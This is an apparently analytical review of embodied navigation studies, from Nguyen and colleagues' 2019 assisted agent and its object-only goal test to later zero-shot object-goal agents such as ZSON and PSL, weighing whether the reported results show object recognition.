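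The two agents with learned help differed only in their training goals. They scored practically the same in seen buildings, but in unseen buildings the agent trained on object-only goals was about 3 points ahead. Nguyen and colleagues say that training directly on these goals gave the best results, but the table supports this only for unseen buildings. The 95% intervals for all these scores extend no more than half a point either way. They come from evaluating each agent five times with different random seeds. They probably do not include the variation from training a new agent, because the intervals for the agent that never asked for help are exactly zero.

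When it had an advisor, the agent could clearly do without the room name in its goal. With learned help and ASKNAV training, it succeeded in 41.63% of the NOROOM tasks in unseen buildings, compared with 34.50% of the ASKNAV tasks. The increase does not mean that the room name was a hindrance, because the two sets contain different tasks and NOROOM accepts objects in any room.

It is unknown how much the agent could have done without the advisor. Nguyen and colleagues report no NOROOM result for an agent that never asks for help, and no room-finding rates for object-only goals.

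### Easy objects, hard objects and a towel

In an appendix, Nguyen and colleagues rank objects and rooms by the agent's success rate when the goal still named the room. The rankings include only objects and rooms with more than 50 tasks each, and they come from one random seed.

The easiest objects included sinks and curtains, and the hardest included fireplaces, stools and armchairs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the easy objects have distinctive features that vary little between examples, while the hard ones vary greatly in shape and colour. If so, the object's appearance affected where the agent stopped, which would be some evidence of recognition. But sinks are mostly in bathrooms and kitchens, which are fairly easy to tell apart from other rooms. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that objects and rooms rank as easier when their tasks happen to have short routes, and the agent did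 worse as routes got longer.

The results for mirrors show how hard it is to separate recognising an object from reaching it. Mirrors were the easiest objects to find in the training buildings but harder to find in new ones, where the agent had more trouble getting to the right room. The mirrors themselves were presumably just as easy to recognise. Objects in offices were hard to find for a similar reason, as the office buildings in the collection contain many rooms that look alike.

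The paper introduces the task with an example run in an unseen building, where the agent, using learned help, had to "find a towel in the kitchen". Early in the run it was in a bathroom with two towels in front of it, and it left without stopping at them. Nobody had told it that the room was a bathroom. It then wandered into an unfamiliar area and asked for help, and the advisor told it to turn 60 degrees right, go forward and turn left, which brought it closer to the kitchen. When it asked again, the advisor answered "Go forward 2 steps, turn 60 degrees right". The kitchen towel was then in view, and the agent walked to it without further help.

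The agent left the bathroom, which is good evidence that it did not stop at just any towel. It may have seen from the fittings that it was in the wrong kind of room, as Nguyen and colleagues imply, but an agent that had not noticed the towels would also have left. The end of the run is equally ambiguous, because the last directions had turned the agent until the towel was in view, and an agent looking only for a kitchen might have stopped at the same place. Repeating the run with the goal "find a towel" would have been more informative, since an agent that recognised towels should then have stopped in the bathroom.

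### Later work

There is no known replication of the transfer test. Nguyen and colleagues released their code and scripts for downloading the data, which give other researchers a starting point for rerunning the test.

In *Help, Anna!*, the first author's next study, Nguyen and Daumé (2019) trained and tested an agent on requests that name only an object, such as "find a mug", so the type of goal did not change between training and testing. They kept the 289 object types and the 2 m radius but replaced the advisor with simulated assistants who know only certain routes. The agent must be near an assistant to ask for help. It then receives directions that a person wrote for the route and a picture of the place where it should leave that route.

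Once the agent leaves the route, it also receives a picture of the view from a goal location, and it has a built-in measure of how closely its current view matches that picture. After asking for help, it could therefore finish the task by matching views, without identifying the mug in the picture.

With help, the agent succeeded in 45.43% of tasks in unseen buildings. With the pictures but not the written directions, it still succeeded in 29.91%. These figures come from a second, deterministic evaluation. Nguyen and Daumé ask other researchers to cite this one because in the first, an agent's behaviour could depend on which other tasks were in the same batch.

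The study includes an agent that never received help, which the NOROOM test lacked. It succeeded in 17.21% of tasks in seen buildings and 8.10% in unseen ones, compared with 5.98% and 6.36% for a script that moved ahead for ten steps. In unseen buildings, the unaided agent, which was trained on object-only goals, therefore beat the script by less than two percentage points. The routes, at about 9 to 32 m, were longer than those in the earlier study, so these results can't replace the missing NOROOM result. They also don't show whether the agent failed to recognise the objects or rarely got near enough to see them.

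## Does the 2019 result show recognition?

Nguyen and colleagues say that their agent "learns to recognize objects" because it did well on goals that named no room. They leave out most of the reasoning between the result and the conclusion, but it seems to go like this:

1. An agent that had learned only to find named rooms would be lost without the room word.
2. The agent was not lost.
3. So the object word was guiding it.
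4. So the agent recognises objects.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The second is fairly secure, but the fourth needs more than the experiment measured.

### What the agent had to lose

The first step assumes that the agent relied on the room word when it had one, but in new buildings it may not have done so much. In ASKNAV tasks there, the agent that never asked for help ended in the right kind of room only 14% of the time and finished an average of 11.3 m from the goal. With learned help, those figures improved to 45% and 5.7 m. If most of the agent's success in new buildings came from the advisor, removing a word from the goal could not reduce that success much, whatever the agent had learned about objects.

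The unaided agent may be a poor guide to what the advised agent learned, because it trained without an advisor and rarely got close enough to the target for the words to matter. An agent that gets directions for part of the way might still use "bathroom" or "towel" to choose its last few moves. This is plausible, but it needs separate evidence, such as the advised agent's score when the goal names the wrong room.

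In familiar buildings, the unaided agent ended in the right kind of room 49% of the time, so its performance could fall further. But Nguyen and colleagues remark that near the end of training the agent "has memorized the training examples". An agent that remembers the way to the towels in a particular house can go there when asked for a towel, without needing the room word or recognising a towel when it arrives.

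Some of the NOROOM tests in familiar buildings may repeat the agent's training tasks with shorter instructions. The researchers kept these tests out of the NOROOM training set, but they don't describe checking them against the ASKNAV training set. So the agent may have already practised going from the same viewpoint to the same towel, with "in the bathroom" added to the goal.

Learned help probably also reduced the effect of the missing word. The help network imitates a script that requests directions when the agent's action probabilities are close to uniform, as they might well be if the agent could not interpret its goal. An agent that is lost without the room word is therefore likely to ask at useful moments. Its budget limits how often it can ask, but in the other tests learned timing scored at least nine points higher than random timing.

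So an agent that understood only room names would probably still have scored well above zero on NOROOM. Nobody has measured that score, so it is hard to say how low a score would have to be to show that an agent was lost.

### Comparing like with like

To show that the agent was not lost, Nguyen and colleagues compare it with one that trained on NOROOM and asked for help at random. The two agents differ in training goals and help policy. The table separates these two changes and gives each difference in percentage points of success rate.

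| Change | Tested on | Seen buildings | Unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random to learned help, both trained on ASKNAV | ASKNAV | +9.1 | +9.5 |
| Random to learned help, both trained on NOROOM | NOROOM | +10.0 | +11.4 |
| NOROOM to ASKNAV training, both with learned help | NOROOM | +0.1 | −3.1 |
| Both changes together, as in the paper's argument | NOROOM | +10.2 | +8.2 |

The combined margin is the sum of the two rows above it, apart from rounding. In familiar buildings, nearly all of the margin comes from better-timed help. In new buildings, better-timed help adds 11.4 points and training on the other kind of goal subtracts 3.1.

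The researchers presumably chose this opponent because it had trained on the very goals in the test, which would make beating it more impressive. But when both sides had learned help, that training added only about three points in new buildings and nothing in familiar ones, while better-timed help added ten or more. The agent could therefore have won by this margin without recognising objects any better than its opponent did.

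A better comparison is between the two agents with learned help. The agent trained with room names matched the other in familiar buildings, and in new ones it achieved 93% of the other's success rate (41.63% against 44.77%). This is good evidence for the second step: an agent learns nearly as much that helps on this test from goals that name both the object and the room as from goals that name only the object.

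The comparison does not show that either agent recognises objects. The agent trained on NOROOM might succeed by going to the usual room, or by following the advisor and stopping at a convenient moment. If so, the near tie shows only that both agents learned the same way to succeed without recognising objects.

The NOROOM test did not include the agent trained on ASKNAV with random help, although Nguyen and colleagues had already trained it for their main results. If the two effects simply add, this agent should score about 43.8% on NOROOM in familiar buildings and 30.3% in new ones. A much lower score would suggest that learned help had been compensating for the missing room word.

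#### How firm the small differences are

The reported intervals make the three-point gap look more certain than it is. Nguyen and colleagues repeated each evaluation because the number of help requests is partly random, so the intervals probably reflect that randomness rather than the variation between training runs.

Another set of results suggests that training could matter a good deal. The researchers trained three agents to ask for help only if they strayed more than a set distance from the route (2 m, 4 m or 8 m) or were about to leave a goal. In familiar buildings, the agents succeeded in 30.4%, 39.5% and 30.7% of tasks, respectively. The 4 m limit may be much better than the other two, but ordinary variation between training runs could produce the same pattern. The reported intervals for these scores, at most 0.13 points either way, would not reveal that variation.

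The choice of test tasks adds uncertainty. For a success rate near 42%, a sample of 5,010 independent tasks gives a 95% interval of about 1.4 points either way, several times wider than the interval in the paper. But the tasks are not independent, because up to 20 of the NOROOM tasks can share the same building and object. The test in new buildings may therefore involve as few as 251 building-object combinations. If all the tasks in a combination had the same outcome, the interval would grow to about six points either way. The real figure must lie between these two, and comparing two agents on the same tasks cancels some of the error.

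The advantage of learned help over random help should hold despite all this, because it appeared with both kinds of training goal and in both kinds of building, and was always at least nine points. The three-point loss comes from a single pair of trained agents. It could be real, or a second round of training could reverse it.

The near tie in familiar buildings has a different weakness, which comes from the time limit. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the agent runs in testing for

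$$T = \min(\bar{L} + 1.95\,s,\ 25)$$

steps, rounded to a whole number, where $\bar{L}$ is the average number of actions in comparable training routes and $s$ is the standard error of that average. With many training routes, $s$ is small and the limit is close to the average. Routes longer than average may then be impossible to finish.

Suppose that routes from hallways to towels take 8, 10, 12, 14 or 16 actions, equally often. The limit would then be about 12 actions, and an agent that makes no mistakes would complete only three routes in five, though the 2 m success radius might shorten its routes by a step or two. The paper gives no score for a perfect agent under this limit. If that score is not far above 54%, the limit might have held both agents to about the same score, and their tie is weak evidence of what they learned.

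#### Why the object-only score was higher

The agent scored higher on NOROOM than on ASKNAV in new buildings (41.6% against 34.5%), probably because NOROOM tasks are easier, with about two goal viewpoints on average compared with about 1.5 for ASKNAV tasks.

Scores from agents trained and tested on the same kind of goal indicate roughly how much easier the NOROOM tasks were. In new buildings, the NOROOM agents scored higher than their ASKNAV counterparts by 8.4 points with random help and 10.3 points with learned help. The transferred agent gained 7.1 points, less than either. Extra goals could account for all three differences, since they help an agent that stops at random as well as one that recognises towels. They do not affect the comparison between two agents on the same NOROOM tasks.

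### Other ways the goal could reach the agent

The object word was not the agent's only source of information about where the target was. So even if the agent was not lost, the third step's conclusion that the word must have guided it does not follow.

The largest other source is the advisor. Its directions come from a route planner that has access to the location of every object, according to *HELP! Training assistive indoor agents to ask for assistance via imitation learning*, Microsoft's blog post about the study. Each answer therefore contains information about where a target such as a towel is, even if the agent cannot recognise one.

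This can matter a lot on a short route. If the time limit is 15 steps, the agent gets two requests in half of its runs. Two well-spaced requests cover eight actions, so on a ten-action route the agent chooses only two for itself, possibly one more move and a stop. If the last answer includes the word "stop", the agent does not have to decide to stop.

On longer routes, the advisor can still bring the agent close. Nguyen and colleagues trained one agent whose advisor took over the controls for four steps at a time and supplied no text. It succeeded in 32.2% of ASKNAV tasks in new buildings, only about two percentage points less than the agents that received written directions, although it also trained for fewer iterations. Most of the benefit of the advisor's help seems to come from putting the agent on the right route.

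The simulator also gives the agent information through the forward action, which favours the shortest path to the target whenever the agent is facing within about 30 degrees of it. For example, an agent might be in a hallway with the living room straight ahead and a bathroom door 20 degrees to the right. Moving forward takes it towards the bathroom if the target is a towel, but the same action from the same position takes it towards the living room if the target is a sofa.

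The agent would have taken the same two paths if it had ignored the goal, so the difference between these runs does not show that it understood the word. Nguyen and colleagues defined the action this way so that their teacher would never recommend a move off the shortest path. That makes sense during training, but in a test the rule gives the agent a small hint at every junction.

The hint helps little by itself. A camera pointing in a random direction is within 30 degrees of the right one about one time in six, and the unaided agent, which had the same forward action, succeeded in only 6.4% of ASKNAV tasks in new buildings. The hint could be more useful with an advisor. Once the agent has followed the advisor's directions to face the right way, it can keep moving forward and the simulator will correct small errors in its heading.

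The time limit could also reveal something about the target, because for NOROOM it depends on the kind of object. An agent heading the right way will tend to run out of time at roughly the distance where such objects usually are. The paper does not say whether running out of time counts as stopping. If it does, an agent that never learned when to stop can still be scored as stopping when it reaches the limit. The code that Nguyen and colleagues released should show how they scored these runs, and whether the five seeds repeated any training.

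Every agent in the NOROOM test had the same simulator and the same allowance of help, so neither can explain a difference between agents. But the better comparison found hardly any difference, which is what one would expect if the agents succeeded mainly because of the advisor. The choice of training goals would then have little effect on their scores.

The three-point loss in new buildings is better evidence that the words matter. There is no obvious reason why an agent that ignored its goal would do worse after training on goals with a room name, although the two training sets also differ in their routes. The run in which the agent was asked for a towel in the kitchen and left a bathroom containing two towels also suggests that the words matter. They probably had some influence, but how much of the 41.6% depended on them is unknown.

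### From the word to the object

Even if the object word guided the agent, the word may have led it only to a room, since "towel" can stand in for "bathroom". An agent trained on NOROOM can learn this association directly from its routes, so this explanation also predicts the near tie.

Microsoft's post describes a more demanding ability. To find a phone, according to the post, an agent has to connect the word "phone" with what a phone looks like and detect when the phone is in its field of view. An agent that goes to the bathroom when given the word "towel" might be able to do neither.

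One reply is that inferring the room from an object's name would often give an agent little help. Pictures, tables, chairs and curtains are among the most common targets in ASKNAV, and a house may have them almost anywhere. But Nguyen and colleagues also note that the most common targets tend to appear many times in a house. An agent is therefore often more likely to end up near one of them by luck.

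The most informative targets would be objects that appear only once in the building and have no usual room. An umbrella might qualify. If the agent found these about as often as other objects at the same distance, the room explanation would be much weaker. The researchers do not break down the NOROOM results by object.

A better reply is that, to succeed, the agent must reach the right room and also stop within 2 m of a goal viewpoint, which an agent that ignored the object would sometimes fail to do. The ASKNAV results allow a rough check, because dividing the success rate by the room-finding rate approximates the probability of success once the agent is in the right room.

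| Help policy | Success ÷ room-finding, seen | Success ÷ room-finding, unseen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| First | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Random | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Learned | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The ratio is only approximate because the two rates count slightly different episodes. A success from the hallway counts towards the success rate but not the room-finding rate, which makes the ratio too high. An episode that ends in a bathroom with no towel counts towards the room-finding rate because the room is the right kind, but the agent cannot normally succeed there, which makes the ratio too low. The size of either error is unknown.

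The ratios of about 0.8 with learned help may reflect the help itself rather than recognition. In new buildings, the ratio rises with help from 0.44 to 0.78. If the advisor only helped the agent find the room, and the agent then stopped without regard to the object, the ratio should stay about the same, or fall if help also brought the agent into larger rooms. The rise suggests that help also affects where in the room the agent stops, which makes sense because the advisor's routes lead to the goal viewpoint and not just to the door.

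The timing of the requests supports this explanation. In familiar buildings, the agent that used all its requests at the start was better at finding the right kind of room than the agent that asked at random times, but it succeeded less often (40% against 43%). Random requests sometimes come late in the run, when the directions can lead right up to the object.

Timing cannot be the whole explanation, since the agent with learned help made more than half of its requests in the first fifth of its steps and still had the highest ratio. It may have saved its remaining requests for when it needed them. It may also have learned to recognise objects better because the advisor brought it to more of them during training. The ratios are consistent with either explanation.

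#### What the chance model gives

The unaided agent's figures are the cleanest, because no advisor could lead it to the object. Its ratio can replace $P(\text{success})/q$ in the chance model. For familiar buildings, a chance rate of $c = 0.4$ gives $r = (0.58 - 0.4)/(1 - 0.4) = 0.30$, so the agent recognises the object about three times in ten. If $c = 0.58$, then $r = 0$ and chance alone explains the agent's successes.

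The paper does not give $c$, but rooms have about five viewpoints on average. In a room of that size with one goal, $c$ is at least 0.2. It rises to 0.4 if one neighbouring viewpoint is within 2 m, and to 0.6 if two are.

| Viewpoints that count, out of five | $c$ | $r$, seen buildings | $r$, unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.6 | Below 0 | Below 0 |

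So the estimate for familiar buildings is either nearly one-half or zero, depending on whether two more viewpoints are within 2 m of the goal. The true value probably differs a lot between a bathroom and a living room.

The results in new buildings suggest that $c$ is not much above 0.44, provided the unaided agent did at least as well as chance there. Applying that value to familiar buildings gives $r$ of at least 0.24, so the agent would have had some ability beyond luck. In a familiar building, however, that ability could be memory of where the towel is. The limit on $c$ is also uncertain, because an agent that often ran out of time just inside the door could do worse than chance.

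With $c = 0.4$, the formula gives $r = 0.63$ in new buildings for the agent with learned help and $r = 0.07$ for the unaided agent. Part of that increase might come from better recognition, but part must come from the advisor's directions, which the chance model leaves out. The high ratios for the agents with help therefore cannot be used to measure recognition.

All these ratios come from goals that still named the room. Nguyen and colleagues give no room-finding rates for NOROOM, so even this rough calculation is impossible for the test that was supposed to settle the question. That test supports the narrower claim that, with an advisor's help, the agent could do nearly as well without the room word as an agent that had never had one. The agent may have recognised some objects, but it could also have achieved the same scores by guessing the room from the object word and then stopping by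 luck or on advice.

### The missing controls

Three more measurements would have made the result much more informative. None needs a new building, and most of the work uses agents that Nguyen and colleagues had already trained.

Researchers could test the unaided agent trained on ASKNAV, without changing it, on the NOROOM tasks, whose goals name the object but not the room. When the goal named the room, this agent succeeded in 28% of tasks in familiar buildings. If its score fell sharply without the room name, the agent with learned help probably owed its good result to the advisor. In new buildings the unaided agent scored only 6%, which leaves little room for a drop, so a better test would start it in the same room as the object, a few moves away. The agent would then not need to find the room, and researchers could see whether it went to the object and stopped.

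One test would give the agent a different object's name while keeping the target, the advisor and the time limit the same. For example, the agent might read "find a sofa" while the advisor continues to direct it to a towel. The drop in success would show how much the agent depended on the word. If success hardly changed, the third step of the argument would fail.

The choice of replacement also matters. If an agent uses the word only to choose a room, replacing "towel" with "sofa" should mislead it, because a sofa suggests a living room, but "sink" should not mislead it much, because a sink also suggests a bathroom. An agent that recognises objects should tend to stop at the sink instead of the towel when it reads "sink". The sink would have to be more than 2 m from any towel, since otherwise both stops would count as successes.

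For each task, a researcher could replace the guesses about $c$ with the measured chance that a random stop in the right room is within 2 m of a goal. This needs no trained agent, only a count of the viewpoints in the room and of those within 2 m of a goal. Agents that wander in from the hallway probably stop near the door more often than in the far corner, so it would be worth adding a second figure for an agent that always stops at the first viewpoint inside the room.

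The calculation would also show which tasks to drop, such as those in bathrooms where every stop counts as a success. The remaining tasks, in rooms where most stops would fail, could show whether an agent that reaches the room does better than chance. Even in those tasks, a high score without help would not show whether the agent stopped for the towel or for the rail it was hanging on.

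## From scene images to object names

An agent that never reads an object's name in training cannot learn from its instructions that towels belong in bathrooms. Several research groups have trained such agents using only scene goals, then tested them on object-only goals such as "sofa", with no further training and no advisor. The agents' scores therefore reflect their own search and their own decisions to stop, which the 2019 test could not isolate. However, whatever turns the word into a goal the agent can use may already contain a good deal of knowledge about sofas.

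Scene goals are popular for training because they require almost no human work. A program can place a camera anywhere in a scanned building, take a picture and give it to the agent as a goal, so nobody has to label objects.

### Replacing the picture with a word

The agent does not use the goal picture directly. An encoder turns the picture $g$ into a list of numbers. The policy $\pi$, the part of the agent that chooses actions, uses this list together with the current camera image $o_t$ and the agent's memory $h_t$:

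$$a_t = \pi\big(o_t,\ h_t,\ f_{\text{image}}(g)\big).$$

In the test, a text encoder turns the word $w$ into a list of the same length, which takes the picture's place:

$$a_t = \pi\big(o_t,\ h_t,\ f_{\text{text}}(w)\big).$$

Switching from scene images to object names without changing the policy requires matching encoders for words and pictures, such as CLIP's. The policy must also have learned to respond to the sofa in a picture, not just to other things sofa pictures share, such as a large room with a rug.

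To get matching encoders, researchers can train the agent and then fit a text encoder to it, or start with a pair that already match. A study from 2022 took each approach.

### Fitting words to a trained agent

In *Zero Experience Required*, Al-Halah, Ramakrishnan and Grauman (2022) trained the agent first. It practised on scene goals for 500 million steps in 72 buildings from Gibson, a collection of scanned interiors. During this training, it learned its own encoder for goal pictures by reinforcement learning, without labels.

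Under the usual reward, which depends only on distance, an agent looking for the view in a picture of an oven could stop nearby while facing a book on the counter and still receive the full reward. To prevent this, the researchers gave half of the success reward only if the agent stopped facing within 25 degrees of the camera's direction. They also varied the goal picture, taking it from the same spot but in a random direction each time. In new buildings, an agent trained with both changes reached 29.2% of scene goals, compared with 22.6% for an agent rewarded for distance alone. The view reward alone gave 24.4% and the varied pictures alone gave 22.0%, so most of the gain required both changes.

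To add object names, they ran an automatic detector over 14,000 pictures from the training buildings and trained a small text encoder for six names, including "bed", "chair" and "toilet". For a picture $x$ and a name $w$, the training loss was

$$L = \begin{cases} 1 - \cos\big(f_{\text{image}}(x), f_{\text{text}}(w)\big) & \text{if } x \text{ shows a } w,\\ \max\big(0,\ \cos(f_{\text{image}}(x), f_{\text{text}}(w))\big) & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

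The cosine is 1 when two encodings point in the same direction, so this loss pulls the encoding of "chair" towards those of pictures with chairs and away from those of other pictures. The agent did not move during this stage, and its policy and picture encoder stayed fixed. Al-Halah and colleagues made encoders for room names, sketches, sounds and edge maps (line drawings of a view) in much the same way.

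The table gives success rates in five new buildings. "Zero-shot" means the agent had no training on the task. The specialist has the same design but was trained from scratch on that task.

| Goal in the test | Zero-shot | Specialist, up to 20 million steps | Transferred agent after up to 20 million steps of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object name | 11.3% | 8.0% | 21.9% |
| Object sketch | 11.4% | 6.7% | 22.0% |
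| Object sound | 4.4% | 6.6% | 18.0% |
| Room name | 11.2% | 8.9% | 27.9% |
| Edge map of a view | 5.4% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

The transferred agent beat the specialist on four of the five tasks, but it had already taken 25 times as many steps moving around buildings. The comparison is good evidence that this practice was useful, but much weaker evidence about whether the agent could recognise a chair. Specialists on objects and rooms needed a little over 22 million steps on average to catch up, so a score of 11.3% is not hard to reach.

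A better control for recognition would give the transferred agent the wrong object name. Al-Halah and colleagues report no such test, so some successes could be chance, since an agent that wanders through a house and stops occasionally will sometimes stop within 1 m of a chair. They found that doubling the camera's resolution improved zero-shot success on object names more than adding depth and position sensors did. Those sensors should mostly help an agent get around, so the result suggests that the improvement came from what the agent sees, but sharper images could also make layouts easier to match.

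The text encoder gives "toilet" one fixed encoding, something like an average of the encodings of all the toilet pictures. If the picture encoder had recorded only layout, this encoding would describe a small room with fittings along the wall. An agent looking for such rooms would find some toilets.

### Starting with an encoder that knows words

Majumdar, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) made a similar objection in *ZSON*. They argue that if an agent learns its picture encoder from scratch, it may just match patterns between its camera image and the goal picture, so the encodings need not contain any information about objects.

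They reversed the order by starting with CLIP, which other researchers had trained on 400 million captioned pictures, and left it unchanged. Captions often mention a sofa but seldom the grain of a wooden floor, so CLIP's encodings should keep the sofa and lose the grain. The agent trained on CLIP encodings of goal pictures from 800 buildings in HM3D, a larger collection of scans. In the test, it received CLIP's encoding of only the object's name.

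CLIP encoded only the goal. A separate network processed the agent's camera image, so the agent had to learn how CLIP's encoding of a goal relates to what the camera shows.

On the object test that Al-Halah and colleagues had used, the ZSON agent succeeded in 31.3% of episodes, compared with 11.3% for their earlier agent. When Majumdar and colleagues trained ZSON in the same 72 buildings and with the same small visual network as the earlier agent, it scored 15.3%, so most of the 20-point gain did not come from CLIP.

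| Visual network for the camera image | Training buildings | Scene goals reached | Object names, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no earlier training | 72 | 33.3% | 15.3% |
| Small, no earlier training | 800 | 31.1% | 20.9% |
| Larger, pretrained on other images | 72 | 37.8% | 24.7% |
| Larger, pretrained on other images | 800 | 36.9% | 31.3% |

Training in more buildings raised success on object names by about six points and slightly lowered it on scene goals. The drops on scene goals may mean little, because the researchers used success on object names to choose which saved version of each agent to report. But the rise on object names is hard to explain if both tests measure the same skill. The tests might differ because an agent can reach a pictured place by matching its layout, but to find a sofa from the word alone, it must respond to something that sofas in many different houses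 have in common.

"Zero-shot" is also a slight overstatement. The agent never trained on object names, but the researchers used its results on them to choose which version to report.

The agent scored 25.5% on an object test in HM3D. Training it for another 100 million steps with object goals raised this to 49.6%. The agent evidently still had a lot to learn after training on scene goals, but it is unclear from the scores alone how much of that was recognising objects and how much was searching and stopping.

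#### Bathroom sinks and kitchen sinks

CLIP accepts phrases as well as single words, so Majumdar and colleagues also tried goals that indicate a room. They told the agent to find a "bathroom sink", a "kitchen sink", a "sink and a toilet" or a "sink and a stove", always starting it at the same spot just inside the front door of one house and facing the same direction. The agent chooses its actions partly at random, so they ran each instruction five times.

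The agent reportedly went to the appropriate rooms, staying out of the kitchen when looking for a bathroom sink and out of bathrooms when looking for a kitchen sink. Since only the instruction changed, the words must have influenced the route. The 2019 study had no comparable test.

Five runs per instruction is very few. An agent that goes to the right room only 55% of the time would still do so in all five runs about one time in twenty. All 20 runs also started from the same spot in the same house.

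The trials also provide little evidence about whether the agent recognises sinks, because every instruction included "sink". Only the room, or an object that suggests one, changed. An agent that ignored "sink" and followed only "bathroom" or "stove" would have taken the same routes. Replacing "bathroom sink" with "bathroom mirror" would have tested whether the agent used the word "sink".

Some of the failures suggest that the agent may respond to the appearance of furniture, if only coarsely. When it started near a bedroom and had to find a dresser, it succeeded in four out of five runs. When it started farther away, it went into the kitchen in all five runs and stopped near the cabinets, which the researchers note look rather like dressers. An agent that had simply linked "dresser" with bedrooms would have had no reason to stop there. In another test, it stopped at a table in three of five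 runs when it was looking for a desk. However, the agent might tend to stop beside the kitchen cabinets whatever the goal, and a test with a different target word from the same starting point would have shown whether it did.

Majumdar and colleagues expect the agent to have trouble with objects in unusual places, such as a stove in a bedroom, but they did not test this.

### The case for semantic neglect

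An agent whose goal image is encoded with CLIP may still reach the pictured place by matching layouts, without learning to use the semantic information in the encoding. *Prioritized Semantic Learning for Zero-shot Instance Navigation* supports this with a pilot experiment on scene goals in HM3D.

One agent in the pilot received its goal picture and camera image through a Sobel filter, which marks places where brightness changes sharply and removes colour and most texture. The agent learned its own encoders for these edge images, and its success rate on scene goals was close to that of the ZSON agent. Another agent, which passed both images through frozen copies of CLIP, did worst. The researchers conclude that an agent can learn to reach scene goals without learning what the pictures show.

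The result is consistent with the argument but does not prove it. An edge image still contains the outline of a toilet, and people recognise objects in line drawings without much trouble. The first agent did not need colour and texture, but it may still have recognised objects by their outlines.

The two agents differed in their training as well as in the content of their images, because only the edge agent could adjust its encoders. CLIP's encodings may convey poorly how far away a wall is or whether a doorway is wide enough, in which case an agent that cannot improve them will navigate badly however well it identifies furniture. The researchers think trainable encoders make an agent good at navigating. To separate the effects of these two differences, someone would have to train an edge agent with frozen encoders or a CLIP agent with trainable ones.

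The edge agent can't take a word as its goal, so the pilot can't show that it would have failed on object names. A different agent, which had learned its own encoder for goal pictures, gives some indication. It was good at scene goals, according to the researchers, but found only 3.7% of objects from written descriptions.

The goal pictures may be partly responsible, because an agent can hardly learn about objects from pictures of walls. When the researchers had CLIP sort the pictures into six kinds of object, "wall" and "room", it labelled most of them "wall" or "room". But CLIP had to choose one of these eight labels, so it could have given those two labels to pictures of other objects, such as bookcases.

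### Making the agent attend to objects

The same study tries to correct the neglect with an agent called PSL, which changes ZSON in several ways:

- A frozen copy of CLIP also encodes the agent's current view, and a small network compares this with the goal.
- At each goal position, a program turns the camera and picks views in which CLIP finds one of six kinds of object most clearly.
- The program also tilts the camera up and down for these pictures, and the agent no longer has to match the tilt to earn its reward.
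- In the test, the agent gets a blend of stored picture encodings in place of the word's encoding.

To make the blend, the system stores about 100,000 encodings $s_i$ of goal pictures from training. Given the word's encoding $z$, it computes

$$z' = \sum_i w_i\, s_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\,\tau \cos(z, s_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\,\tau \cos(z, s_j)}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the blend favours the closest matches. The agent then navigates to $z'$ as if it were a picture.

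PSL succeeded in 42.4% of the HM3D object episodes, compared with 25.5% for ZSON. The researchers also tested partial versions. The last column of the table covers a harder test in which a written description specifies one particular object.

| Changes to ZSON | Object name | One described object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 10.6% |
| CLIP comparison of view and goal | 33.7% | 13.0% |
| Selected goal pictures | 30.4% | 11.8% |
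| Both | 35.0% | 12.3% |
| Both, with tilted views and the relaxed reward | 42.4% | 16.5% |

On object names, the new architecture alone added 8.2 points and the choice of pictures alone added 4.9. Together they added 9.5, so their benefits overlap. Tilting the views and relaxing the reward added another 7.4, as one would expect if requiring an exact match had kept the agent focused on layout. But the same changes reduced the success of ZSON's original design at finding an object shown in a picture from 12.7% to 10.8%. Relaxing the reward seems to help only an agent that can compare something other than layout.

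Some of the gains credited to the architecture in the table may come from the blended encodings. The full PSL agent found 6.6% of described objects with the plain text encoding, fewer than ZSON, and 16.5% with the blend. An agent without the new architecture scored 12.4% with the blend, so part of the improvement did not depend on PSL's design. The study does not report which of the partial versions used the blend.

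Differences of one or two percentage points are also unreliable here, because the study gives ZSON's success rate at finding pictured objects as 14.6% in one comparison and 12.7% in another.

PSL never trained on the object names, but its goal pictures were chosen using the same six kinds of object that appeared in the object test, so its training favoured the things it would later have to find. This advantage cannot fully explain its performance, because it also beat ZSON by 11.3 points on 15 other kinds of object in Matterport3D buildings.

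#### Any chair or one particular chair

Looking for one described object seems a better test of recognition, because the agent cannot succeed by finding just any chair. The test has 1,000 episodes and 795 different objects. A vision-language model wrote the descriptions, which cover each object's colour, material and surroundings. One describes a double bed with a beige bamboo frame, with a table and a window nearby.

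ZSON's success falls from 25.5% on object names to 10.6% on described objects, and PSL's from 42.4% to 16.5%. The described-object test has fewer acceptable targets, longer and harder language, and different episodes, so these drops don't isolate how badly the agents tell one chair from another.

The researchers gave one system, ESC, only the object's category in both tests because it could not process long descriptions. Its success rate still fell from 39.2% to 6.5%. Difficult language cannot explain this fall, most of which probably came from having one acceptable target instead of several.

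A rough calculation suggests the same about PSL. Suppose an agent finds beds well but cannot tell them apart, and stops at each bed in the house equally often. With $k$ beds, its success rate on a particular bed would be its success rate on beds in general divided by $k$. PSL's fall corresponds to $k = 42.4/16.5 \approx 2.6$, a plausible number of beds or chairs for a house. So the scores are consistent with an agent that uses only the category from the description.

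The descriptions do seem to help a little. An agent that appears to have ZSON's design found 8.2% of the objects when it had only the category name, and 10.8% when it also had the attributes in text form. But the extra words may have told it where to look. In one example run, PSL passed a plant with pink flowers and stopped at one in a black pot, as the description required. The description also mentioned a glass dining table and four white chairs, though, and the agent could have been looking for those.

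### Geometry, sliding and success

In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) studied agents with scene goals, which had to stop within 1 m of a pictured place. The pictures were taken from random positions and often showed no particular object, so the main task was to work out where the camera had been.

They trained every agent under the same conditions and compared several ways of combining the goal picture with the camera image. They also varied a setting in the Habitat simulator called sliding, which lets an agent that walks into a wall glide along it. Without sliding, the agent stops at the wall, as a real robot would, and often has to turn before it can move again. The table gives success rates for agents trained and tested with the same setting.

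| How the agent combines the two images | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Encodes them separately, with the *Zero Experience Required* network | 12.5% | 13.2% |
| Stacks them into one input | 83.2% | 44.6% |
| Stacks them and rearranges small patches | 83.6% | 31.7% |
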